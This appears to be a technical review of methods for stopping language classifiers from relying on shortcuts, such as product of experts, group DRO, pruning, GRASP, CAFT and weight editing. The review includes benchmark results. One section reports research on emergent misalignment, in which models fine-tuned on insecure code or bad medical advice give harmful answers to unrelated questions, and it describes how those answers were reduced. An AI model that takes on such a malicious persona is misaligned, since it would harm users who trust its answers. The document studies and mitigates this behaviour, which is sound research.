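Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels for its balanced set, but not for the much larger training set. Its text results cover negation words and mentions of eight social groups. The frozen layers keep whatever they learned about the shortcut, so another classifier could still use it, just as classifiers could recover gender from debiased word embeddings.

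### Richer contexts, abstention and fewer training examples

Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing is limited, but they propose three alternatives from earlier research rather than concluding that the solution must be a new architecture or loss.

The first is to add text with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor to both task datasets and pretraining text. A model might see "amazing" only in positive reviews, but if it has learned how negation works, it should still understand "not amazing". The model can then keep the usual association as its default and learn when it doesn't apply. This also changes the data, but the aim is to teach the model how context affects meaning, not to make each word uninformative.

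The second is to let models decline to answer or ask for more information. Most classification tasks require a label for every input, and Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this encourages a model to guess from spurious correlations because it loses nothing by guessing. They suggest training on questions that have no answer and having models abstain when uncertain, which they hypothesize would reduce reliance on shortcuts. But the model in their own example is 99.99% confident about an ambiguous film review, so it would not abstain. Abstaining may also help some groups more than others, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, the source of the six MNLI groups, states in its title.

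Their third proposal is to stop fine-tuning on large datasets where possible, and instead give a pretrained model an instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few examples (few-shot). The model would then not be exposed to most of the patterns that crowdworkers left in the training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest considering this when the best models are close to human performance on a task, and putting the effort into larger test sets. They acknowledge that a model could still learn shortcuts from the few examples or from its pretraining text.

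Developers now often use large models in this way, but the available evidence suggests that it doesn't remove the problem. The gap of about six points that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found between guessable and other MNLI pairs came from a model given only an instruction. A fair test would compare the same model when given an instruction, when given a few examples and after full fine-tuning, using the same usual-labels and unusual-labels sets each time.

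## What can a different training objective or architecture do?

Changing the training objective can make a classifier rely less on a shortcut even if the training examples stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from BERT-sized models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. Nine such methods raised HANS accuracy from about 62% to between 64% and 69%. Ordinary training of a larger or better-pretrained model raised accuracy more than any of these methods did.

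### Training alongside a biased model

Product of experts, the method that Wu and colleagues combined with their generated data, starts with a model that can use little except the shortcut. In NLI, this may be a classifier that reads the hypothesis without the premise. Developers train this biased model first and freeze it. They then train the main model on the complete examples, but calculate the loss from the combined prediction of the two:

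p̂(k) = p(k) b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) b(j)

Here p(k) is the probability that the main model assigns to label k, and b(k) is the probability that the biased model assigns to it. After training, developers discard the biased model and use the main one.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed this approach at about the same time. The "residual" is whatever the biased model fails to predict, which the main model has to learn.

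The loss is −log p̂(y), where y is the correct label. Each training step raises the main model's score for y in proportion to 1 − p̂(y). Suppose there are three labels and the main model gives each a probability of a third. The combined prediction p̂ is then the same as the biased model's. With product of experts, 1 − p̂(y) is therefore only 0.10 if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but 0.95 if it gives it 0.05. In ordinary training it would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 in both cases.

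| Main model's probability for the correct label | Pull in ordinary training | Pull if the biased model gives it 0.9 | Pull if the biased model gives it 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.51 |

Both models divide the remaining probability equally between the other two labels. If the biased model has learned that "nobody" signals contradiction, the main model will learn very little from the thousands of contradictions containing that word and a lot from the 13 exceptions.

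Clark and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. If the labels are also equally common, the true probability of each label is proportional to its probability given the shortcut times its probability given the rest of the input. The biased model supplies the first, so the main model only has to learn the second.

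They also showed what can happen when the assumption is false by adding a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the examples, this token indicated the correct label with 90% probability, and in the other 20% it was random. A second token at the end indicated which of these two groups the example belonged to. The biased model received only the first token, so it relied on that token even when it was random. The main model received both and learned to cancel the biased model's mistakes.

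That worked in training, but left the main model with a bias in the opposite direction. On its own, the main model gave the label indicated by a random token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

Their solution, called learned-mixin, raises b(k) to a power g(x) that the main model computes for each example. Setting g to 0 ignores the biased model, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. In the same experiment, g was almost exactly 0 for the random tokens and averaged 1.91 for the others, and the average probability rose to 34.5%. However, the main model can also learn the shortcut and set g to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they had to tune its strength on the test set, so those results may be too optimistic.

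### How much did the HANS results improve?

He and colleagues compared three biased models. One used only the hypothesis, and another added up the embeddings of the words in each sentence, ignoring their order. The third used handcrafted features, including the overlap between the sentences and the presence of "not". The table shows results for two main models, BERT-base and ESIM, which is based on an LSTM and lacks BERT's pretraining. The HANS figures are F1 scores for the pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second, averaged over the test's three subsets.

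| Training | BERT, MNLI accuracy | BERT, HANS F1 | ESIM, MNLI accuracy | ESIM, HANS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 6.7 | 78.1% | 3.5 |
| Hypothesis-only biased model | 84.3% | 48.1 | 75.0% | 18.7 |
| Word-embedding biased model | 82.1% | 48.3 | 68.8% | 19.1 |
| Handcrafted biased model | 81.7% | 57.7 | 68.9% | 35.8 |

A later set of slides, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), gives the ordinary BERT model a HANS score of 36.4, compared with 6.7 in the paper. The other BERT figures match. The best result is therefore an improvement of 51 points according to the paper, or 21 according to the slides. The paper's figure is easier to check because the paper gives a separate score for each subset.

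According to the slides, better knowledge of the shortcut leads to larger improvements. This was clearly true for ESIM, but less so for BERT. The hypothesis-only model had no information about word overlap, yet using it produced 41 of the 51 points. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it led to a higher score than the handcrafted features (79.8 against 70.9).

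Longer training may explain part of the improvement. He and colleagues trained BERT for four passes over the data in ordinary training, but for eight when using the biased models. According to the slides, HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy levels off, and longer ordinary fine-tuning can outperform a debiasing method. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the objective.

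HANS may also exaggerate the original problem, as Joshi and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-large suggested. The difference is even larger for BERT-base, which without debiasing correctly classified 82.5% of MNLI's own examples with high word overlap but no entailment, compared with 12.9% on HANS.

The improvements were smaller for negation words, which are closer to the lexical bias that Serrano and colleagues measured. On a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true", BERT's F1 score for entailment was 2.4 after ordinary training, 4.3 with the handcrafted features and 17.9 with the word-embedding model. The added phrases may also confuse a model in other ways, as He and colleagues note.

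### Is this just another kind of reweighting?

Product of experts largely amounts to reweighting the training examples, with weights that change continually according to what both models predict. An example's effective weight is its pull in product of experts divided by its pull in ordinary training. In the earlier calculation, an example that the biased model gets right has a weight of about 0.15 when the main model is undecided and 0.06 when it is 90% sure of the correct label. For an exception, the same change in the main model's confidence raises the weight from 1.4 to 5.1.

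He and colleagues explain that at one extreme, where the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the example has no effect on training, as if it had been deleted. At the other extreme, where the biased model gives every label the same probability, the example has its ordinary effect.

Product of experts also uses information that a single weight per example can't express. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token that almost always ruled out one label without favouring either of the others. The biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in nearly every example, so weighting each example by 1 − b(y) barely changed their relative influence, and this kind of reweighting performed poorly. In product of experts, the biased model has already ruled out one label, so the main model gains little from learning to do the same.

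This flexibility doesn't remove the problem that fixed weights have when training continues for a very long time. As the main model approaches certainty, the effective weights in the example settle at about 0.06 and 9.5, so the mathematical argument about fixed weights then applies to them too, at least for a linear classifier on separable data.

A new objective also can't replace missing examples. He et al. point out that if the shortcut gives the correct label in every training example, a perfect biased model leaves the main model nothing to learn. In that case, they suggest collecting or generating more data. The word "recess", which never appears with one of SNLI's labels, would pose a similar problem.

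### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't need a biased model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose 95% of the examples fit a shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut might have a loss of 0.1 on those examples and 2.0 on the rest, for an average of 0.195. Another model might have a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training would favor the first model because its average loss is lower, but group DRO would favor the second because its worst group loss is 0.3 instead of 2.0.

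In practice, group DRO adjusts the groups' weights during training, so it is another form of adaptive reweighting. It needs a group label for every training example. Developers usually also need group labels for validation examples to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

These requirements are manageable for one known shortcut. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on MNLI's six groups. The method would be much harder to use for the thousands of SNLI words that Serrano and colleagues tried to balance, because the groups would overlap and many would be very small. If many of a group's labels are wrong, its loss could also stay high, and the method might keep increasing the influence of those wrong labels.

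*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* examined how group DRO achieves its gains. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO with early stopping. Retraining the last layer of each model on balanced held-out data brought these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, including MNLI, no method for protecting rare groups beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining.

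Most of the group DRO models trained without early stopping did poorly on the worst group. Retraining the last layer improved them significantly, so their features were still useful.

Group DRO has had mixed results against social bias in text. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, fine-tuned several models to fill in missing words in sentences about gender, race and religion, treating each category as a group. They tested the models on StereoSet, where an unbiased model would score 50%. Group DRO lowered RoBERTa's score from 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences to 58.6%, but BERT's score hardly changed (59.2% and 59.8%).

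These results may be weak evidence about group DRO. The paper's formula for it multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, and the sum of these is the ordinary average loss, not the worst group's. This could be a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, the experiment didn't test group DRO. Gandhi and colleagues also ran each method only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

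### Looking for correlations that stay the same

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019. This method compares several training environments, such as datasets from different sources, and looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. If Φ turns an input into features, w is the last layer that turns those features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

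minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w, Φ), where the same w must also minimise Rₑ(w, Φ) in each environment separately

Suppose a word gives the correct label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, while a genuine feature gives it 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each environment would favour the word, which is right 80% of the time on average. But the best prediction from the word is 90% confidence in one environment and 70% in the other, so no single last layer is ideal for both. The best prediction from the genuine feature is 75% confidence in both, so the same last layer can be ideal for both, as the condition requires.

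Finding an exact solution is difficult with a neural network, so the usual version adds a penalty that grows if a small change to the last layer would reduce the loss in any one environment.

Invariant risk minimisation needs environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, though nobody has to name the shortcut. Randomly dividing SNLI in two would not help, because the word "nobody" would predict contradiction almost equally well in both halves. Combining SNLI with a dataset collected differently might help, but only with shortcuts that the datasets don't share. A large model can also make the method's penalty very small by fitting every training example with near certainty, whichever features it uses.

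Dranker, He and Belinkov tested the method on NLI in 2021. It did only slightly better than ordinary training on data with naturally occurring biases. The results also depended on the random seed, the dataset size, and how common and strong the bias was.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Developers can also use product of experts without a list of shortcuts. They train a weak model on the whole input and assume that whatever it learns easily is a shortcut. They may weaken the model by training it on very few examples or by making it very small.

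In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested both kinds of weak model with BERT-base on MNLI. One was trained on only 2,000 examples, and the other was a tiny two-layer BERT. They used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that are easy for the weak model. The table's last column shows accuracy on entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

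| Training | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Weak model trained on few examples | 81.0% | 67.1% | 74.8% |
| Very small weak model | 83.0% | 67.8% | 72.4% |

Both methods improved accuracy on HANS by more than five points, but lowered it on the pairs with negation. Testing only on HANS would suggest that the model had become less biased, although it had become worse at handling negation, one of the best-known lexical shortcuts in NLI. Weak models may learn word overlap more easily than negation, or the main model may have learned to depend more on negation as overlap became less useful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

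Newer methods try to find the shortcut in each example. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, first trained a classifier and estimated how much each word contributed to its prediction. They treated the three most influential words in each example as possible shortcuts. During a new round of training, they sometimes hid those words and penalised the model if its prediction changed:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the predictions with and without the words)

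The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second classifier received only the three words. When its predictions were very confident, the method hid the words more often because it treated the example as likely to contain a shortcut.

This raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% and on the hard MNLI examples from 77.0% to 78.8%, with no loss on ordinary MNLI examples (84.5%). But an influential word may be genuine evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of "excellent" in a film review, where hiding the word would remove much of the sentence's meaning. To reduce this problem, they hid words only some of the time, which worked better than always hiding them. The method still doesn't distinguish between words that are influential because the model misuses them and words that are influential because the reader needs them.

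Gandhi and colleagues tried to remove the need for predefined groups in distributionally robust optimisation. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small neural network to sort sentences into six groups, then trains on the examples with the highest losses in each. BERT's StereoSet score fell from 59.2% after ordinary fine-tuning to 52.3%, and RoBERTa's from 65.1% to 54.9%. Although they describe the method as independent of lists of biased words, it still needs each sentence's category because it gives more weight to sentences about less common categories of people. The sentences came from templates that included these categories, which ordinary text would not.

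### Do models just switch to another shortcut?

Model-side methods have the same weakness as reweighting if they discourage one shortcut and leave others available. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this by building six tasks, each with two known shortcuts. The first was a token that usually appeared with one label, and the second was a pattern of matching or differing tokens in the two texts. The researchers gave the debiasing methods information about only the first shortcut, then measured how often the model's predictions agreed with the second.

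A figure of 50% for the hidden shortcut means the model ignored it, and 100% means the model always followed it. The accuracy columns come from test examples that contained neither shortcut. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Task | Follows hidden shortcut, ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Accuracy, ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
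| Compare two numbers | 53% | 59% | 60% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Recognise synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 99.9% | 100% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| Reason with "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 100% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 73% | 100% | 100% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% |

Reweighting and product of experts almost completely stopped BERT from using the targeted shortcut, but made it rely more on the hidden one in all six tasks. The change was smallest in the number task, which BERT could already do well. In the pronoun task, where its accuracy was no better than guessing, it switched entirely to the hidden shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues report that DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, showed the same overall pattern.

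They also tested confidence regularisation, which trains a model to make less certain predictions on examples that the biased model gets right with high confidence. If there are two labels, and an ordinary model and the biased model both give the correct one a probability of 90%, the new training target for that label is about 55%. This method increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, but it was less effective at removing the targeted shortcut.

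In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues included only the targeted shortcut. Reweighting raised accuracy on the number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, and product of experts raised it to 95.2%. BERT didn't learn the pronoun task with either method, and its accuracy there stayed close to 50%. Removing a shortcut can therefore help only if the model is able to learn the real task. A more capable model might learn the pronoun task once the shortcut was gone.

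These artificial tasks make the effect easy to see, but they don't show how common it is in real data. Accuracy on negation fell in Meissner and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the effect may occur in real data too.

A model that stops following the targeted shortcut may still keep information about it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained separate classifiers to detect biases in the internal representations of debiased models. Ravichander and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that debiasing may make a model encode a bias more strongly.

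One possible explanation is that a main model trained with product of experts has to detect the shortcut to correct the biased model's mistakes, as it did when Clark and colleagues added the random tokens. It would then represent the shortcut clearly without using it in the usual way, so the result doesn't prove that debiasing failed. But the shortcut could affect predictions again if someone later fine-tuned the model on biased data.

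### Pruning, architecture and pretraining

Another approach is to remove parts of a trained model. Meissner and colleagues took a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and kept its parameters fixed. They then trained a score for each parameter, using the same focal loss as before, and set every parameter with a low score to zero. The resulting pruning mask, a list of which parameters to keep, takes up much less space than a second model, and developers can turn it off to restore the original behaviour.

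With the weak model trained on 2,000 examples, masking raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.4% to 81.9%. Pruning with an ordinary loss reached 64.2% on HANS, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on the debiasing loss. The choice of biased model also mattered, since a mask trained with a hypothesis-only model reached only 64.3% on HANS but slightly improved accuracy on entailed pairs with negation, from 78.5% to 79.0%.

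The masks removed more parameters from the early layers and from the attention components, which combine information from different words. Meissner and colleagues suggest that these parts may encode the biases, or that changes to the early layers may do less damage to performance on the task.

The table below compares several methods with ordinary training. The debiasing results all use BERT-base and come from Li and colleagues, who took some of them from earlier papers. The results for larger or differently pretrained models come from He. Small differences between rows may therefore reflect differences in training or in the MNLI evaluation set.

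| Model and training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| BERT-base, learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| BERT-base, method of Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| BERT-base, confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| BERT-base, DBR | 84.5% | 68.6% |
| BERT-base, pruning mask | 81.8% | 68.7% |
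| BERT-large, ordinary | 86.2% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also model a dataset's biases to train a more robust classifier. Their method and learned-mixin lost little accuracy on MNLI but also gained little on HANS. DBR did better on this trade-off. Li and colleagues write that it outperformed every other debiasing technique on HANS, although the pruning mask scored 0.1 points higher in their table.

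RoBERTa-base has the same basic architecture as BERT-base, so its 12-point advantage on HANS probably comes mostly from its pretraining. RoBERTa's advantage was smaller on PAWS, a similar test for duplicate-question detection, where accuracy was 36.1% for BERT-base and only 39.5% for RoBERTa-large.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* provides broader evidence from images. The researchers trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, varying the architecture and pretraining. They then retrained each model's last layer on balanced data to measure how useful its features were. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary data generally had better worst-group accuracy after this retraining. ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a large image collection, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

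Convolutional networks and transformers showed no qualitative difference, so the results don't favour one general design. Much of the success also came from pretraining. A ConvNext Large model with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group, and training the whole model on the dataset raised that to only 94.3%. The pretraining data already included many of the same types of bird. A smaller study of BERT models on MNLI also found that pretraining was crucial, but that the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

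There is very little evidence that an architecture designed to resist shortcuts would help a text classifier. None of these experiments compared such an architecture with a conventional model of the same size and with the same pretraining.

Architecture can still limit what debiasing achieves. He et al. tested Decomposable Attention, a model that ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". When they used the handcrafted biased model to discourage it from relying on word overlap, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. Word overlap had been a useful shortcut, and the model couldn't learn to use word order instead.

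Pretraining seems to help a model learn more from a few exceptions to a spurious correlation, but even better-pretrained models still need those exceptions in the labelled data. Slides by He report that MNLI has 727 examples in which the sentences share most of their words but the first does not entail the second. When researchers removed examples of this kind from the training set, even RoBERTa-large did much worse on HANS.

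## Can shortcuts be blocked or removed inside today's large language models?

Individual shortcuts, at least, can be blocked or removed. Since 2025, researchers have weakened particular shortcuts in models with up to 32 billion parameters, roughly 300 times as many as BERT-base. Some methods restrict what a model can learn during fine-tuning, some change the weights afterwards, and others combine predictions for several versions of an input. Most need no new training data, but they all either rely on an assumption about what the shortcut looks like or require the developer to know the shortcut in advance.

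### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

Some of this work concerns shortcuts broader than a link between a word and a label. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training data presented the same code as educational.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a spurious correlation. Every training example contains insecure code and also reads as if a malicious programmer had written it. Nothing in the data separates the two, so the model learns both, and the malicious persona then affects its answers on other topics.

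Their method, GRASP, is meant to let the model learn the task without the persona. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a correction, ΔW, into a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction v in a layer's input and adds to one direction u in the layer's output. Each has a size σ, and GRASP treats the largest component as the shortcut.

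This depends on three assumptions. First, the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, though not always by the same amount. Second, the task is varied enough that its own effect on the weights is spread over many directions. Third, the pretrained model predicts the shortcut so poorly that the shortcut's average effect on the weights is far larger than the task's.

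Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the match between the first component and the true shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about

1 − 2/(a√r)

Here a is the strength of the shortcut's average push divided by the strength of the task's, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. A further error term shrinks as the dataset grows. If a is 5 and r is 25, the match is at least 0.92. If a is 1 and r is 4, the formula gives zero, so no match is guaranteed.

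To use GRASP, developers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the first component for each weight matrix. They then discard that model and fine-tune again from the original weights. At every step of the second run, they remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the recorded component:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along that component. The second run can therefore change the weights in any direction except the one identified as the shortcut. In practice, the optimiser still changes them slightly in that direction. In one of the models tested, the share of the update along the blocked component was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning.

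### How well did GRASP work?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code and on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on subtly wrong medical advice. They also trained the chat model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and measured how often its answers leaned right on topics such as immigration and gun control.

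| Training data | Unwanted answers, ordinary training | Unwanted answers, GRASP | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first two experiments, the unwanted answers are misaligned ones, excluding incoherent text, and the task itself is harmful. The coding score, for example, is the share of the model's programs that contain a vulnerability. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time. GRASP kept 98% of the coding score, or 97% of the increase over the original model.

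The coding model gave no misaligned answers when asked eight general questions 100 times each. Its true rate on these questions could still be as high as about 0.4%, and the rate could be different for other questions. The roughly fivefold reduction in the medical experiment is also based on small numbers, about 22 misaligned answers before and four after.

On the Reddit data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of right-leaning answers from 33.6% by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP cut that increase to 6.1 points. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that GRASP also produced better financial content than ordinary fine-tuning. But even with GRASP, fine-tuning on these posts made the content worse than the original model's, which had scored 1.69.

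### Blocking new learning or removing a concept

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a more drastic alternative, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, developers use labels to find a direction that represents the unwanted concept in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. During fine-tuning, they remove that direction from every activation, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from word embeddings. The model can't use the direction for anything, even if the task legitimately requires it. GRASP doesn't need labels, and it leaves the activations alone, so the model can still use what it learned about the concept in pretraining.

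On insecure code, one version of CAFT left 0.5% of answers misaligned and scored 84.8% on the task, while another left 2.4% misaligned and scored 87.3%. After two passes through the data, GRASP left no misaligned answers and scored 86.2%, and a third pass raised its score to 92.3%. GRASP therefore had only about four fewer misaligned answers in 800 than the first version of CAFT, and much of its lead in task score came from the third pass.

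CAFT did better in the medical experiment, where Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted it to use the directions GRASP had found. It left more misaligned answers than GRASP (1.3% versus 0.5%) but had a higher task score (2.85 versus 2.28).

They also tried GRASP's projection with a direction taken from labelled examples. With this direction, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass and 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. They think the model had learned to represent the persona along new directions. Blocking one direction, like balancing one set of words, can leave others available. With GRASP's own directions, misalignment did not rebound in this way over three passes, the longest run they report.

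GRASP's assumptions fit a persona better than they fit lexical bias. "Nobody" appears in fewer than 1% of SNLI's training examples, so it can't push the weights the same way in every example, and thousands of other words have their own correlations. The theory extends to shortcuts that span several components, but the experiments blocked only one component per weight matrix.

### Removing part of the update afterwards

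Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, use the same decomposition but keep the largest components. They fine-tune all of a model's weights, without LoRA, and subtract the original weights to get the update ΔW. They then remove the smaller components of ΔW and add the rest back to the original weights, with no further training.

They tested models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters on four datasets. In CivilComments, the shortcut links mentions of identity groups with toxicity. In MNLI, QQP and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the shortcut is the overlap between the two texts in each example. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut helps and those where it misleads. The method reduced this gap by between 23% and 68% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

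According to the paper's abstract, the reduction on CivilComments is "up to 5×". That would be 80%, but the largest reduction in the detailed results is 68%, or about threefold.

The best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the components. This discarded much of the update, since about three quarters of the components were needed to account for 90% of its squared size. Truncation may therefore work partly by undoing much of the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge this but did not measure how much of the improvement it explains. It probably does not explain all of it, since keeping randomly selected components on CivilComments gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

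They describe the method as label-free, and the truncation itself uses no labels. But they chose the best setting for each case by measuring the gap between groups, which requires group labels. A developer without those labels wouldn't know whether to keep 5% or 20%.

### Is the shortcut in the first component or the last ones?

GRASP and spectral truncation seem to contradict each other, because GRASP assumes that the shortcut dominates the update, while spectral truncation keeps only the dominant components. Each may be right for different data.

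In GRASP's experiments, most or all of the training examples shared the unwanted style, while the task covered many topics. The style therefore affected the weights consistently, and the task's effects were more scattered. Sun and Troitskii studied classification, where the genuine task is the same in every example but the shortcut fails in some. They suggest that the consistent task pattern ends up in the largest components and the less reliable shortcut in the smaller ones.

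The type of fine-tuning may matter too. GRASP uses LoRA, which limits each update to a small number of components. Sun and Troitskii also trained LoRA models on CivilComments and found that none matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning while keeping the gap comparably small. They think LoRA forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components.

Another of their experiments doesn't fit either account neatly. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive ones. On a balanced test, the fine-tuned model relied heavily on the marker and was 51% accurate, compared with 88% for the original model. Keeping only the largest 5% of components almost eliminated its reliance on the marker and raised accuracy to 87%, nearly restoring the original behaviour. If the first few components had contained the shortcut, it should have survived. Even a shortcut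 that dominates training may therefore be spread over many components, at least in full fine-tuning.

The right method depends on what the first component represents. If it represents a malicious persona, truncation will keep the persona and may discard part of the task. If it represents the task, GRASP will stop the model from learning some of that task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the leading components and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether they are spurious. Neither team compared the two methods on the same model and data.

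### Editing the weights of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which gives irrelevant information more chances to mislead them. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to maths problems without changing the answers, then tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 65.2% on the original problems to 53.7% on the altered ones.

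Most textbook problems mention only numbers that matter, so a model may learn to use every number it is given. This tendency may have a similar cause to a correlation between a word and a label, though it is not one itself.

For each model, Fu and colleagues collected up to 20 problems that it solved only when an irrelevant detail was left out. They compared the model's activations with and without the detail to find directions associated with distraction. One comparison used the same written solution for both versions of a problem, which isolated the immediate effect of the added detail. The other used the model's own solution to each version and captured broader changes, such as repeatedly questioning a correct step.

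They then found the neurons that contributed most to the first direction and the attention heads that contributed to the second. For each of these, they changed the output weights W to

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

Here, I is the identity matrix and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. The edited part can no longer add anything along d, but its other effects stay the same. This edit permanently changes selected weights and requires no training, whereas CAFT makes a similar subtraction from activations during fine-tuning.

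Average accuracy rose to 65.5% on the altered problems and 67.2% on the originals. The gap, measured as a share of accuracy on the original problems, fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. Accuracy did not improve everywhere; for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 73.5% to 71.3% on one set of original problems.

Some of the gain may come from shorter reasoning, since answers to the altered problems became 23% shorter and the experiment cut off any response at 16,384 tokens. But shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because four methods designed to reduce overthinking shortened the answers even more, and the best of them reached only 62.7% on the altered problems.

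Fu and colleagues found the directions using one set of problems, and the edits also helped on four other sets. But every test involved irrelevant information in maths problems, and they say other tasks and kinds of change remain untested.

### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

The methods so far need access to a model's weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the weights unchanged and edit the input when someone uses the model. If gender is the shortcut, they make one version of a biography about a man and one about a woman, then average the model's predictions for the two:

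f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the input with the shortcut set to the value s, M(xₛ) is the model's probability for the label, and the weights wₛ(x) add up to 1. If the edits change only the shortcut and the weights don't depend on its original value, the result doesn't depend on that value either.

Suppose the model has to distinguish attorneys from paralegals. In its training data, the two jobs are equally common, but 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women. The table shows the results for two people, one whose work alone would indicate a 60% chance of being an attorney and one whose work would indicate an 80% chance, assuming the model has learned the training data's probabilities exactly.

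| Chance based on the work alone | Prediction for male version | Prediction for female version | Average with equal weights | Average with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 7% | 52% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% | 58% | 80% |

Equal weights rank the two people correctly but make the model underconfident. The ideal weight for each version is the probability of that gender in the training data given the description of the work. For the first person, the weights are 59% for the male version and 41% for the female one.

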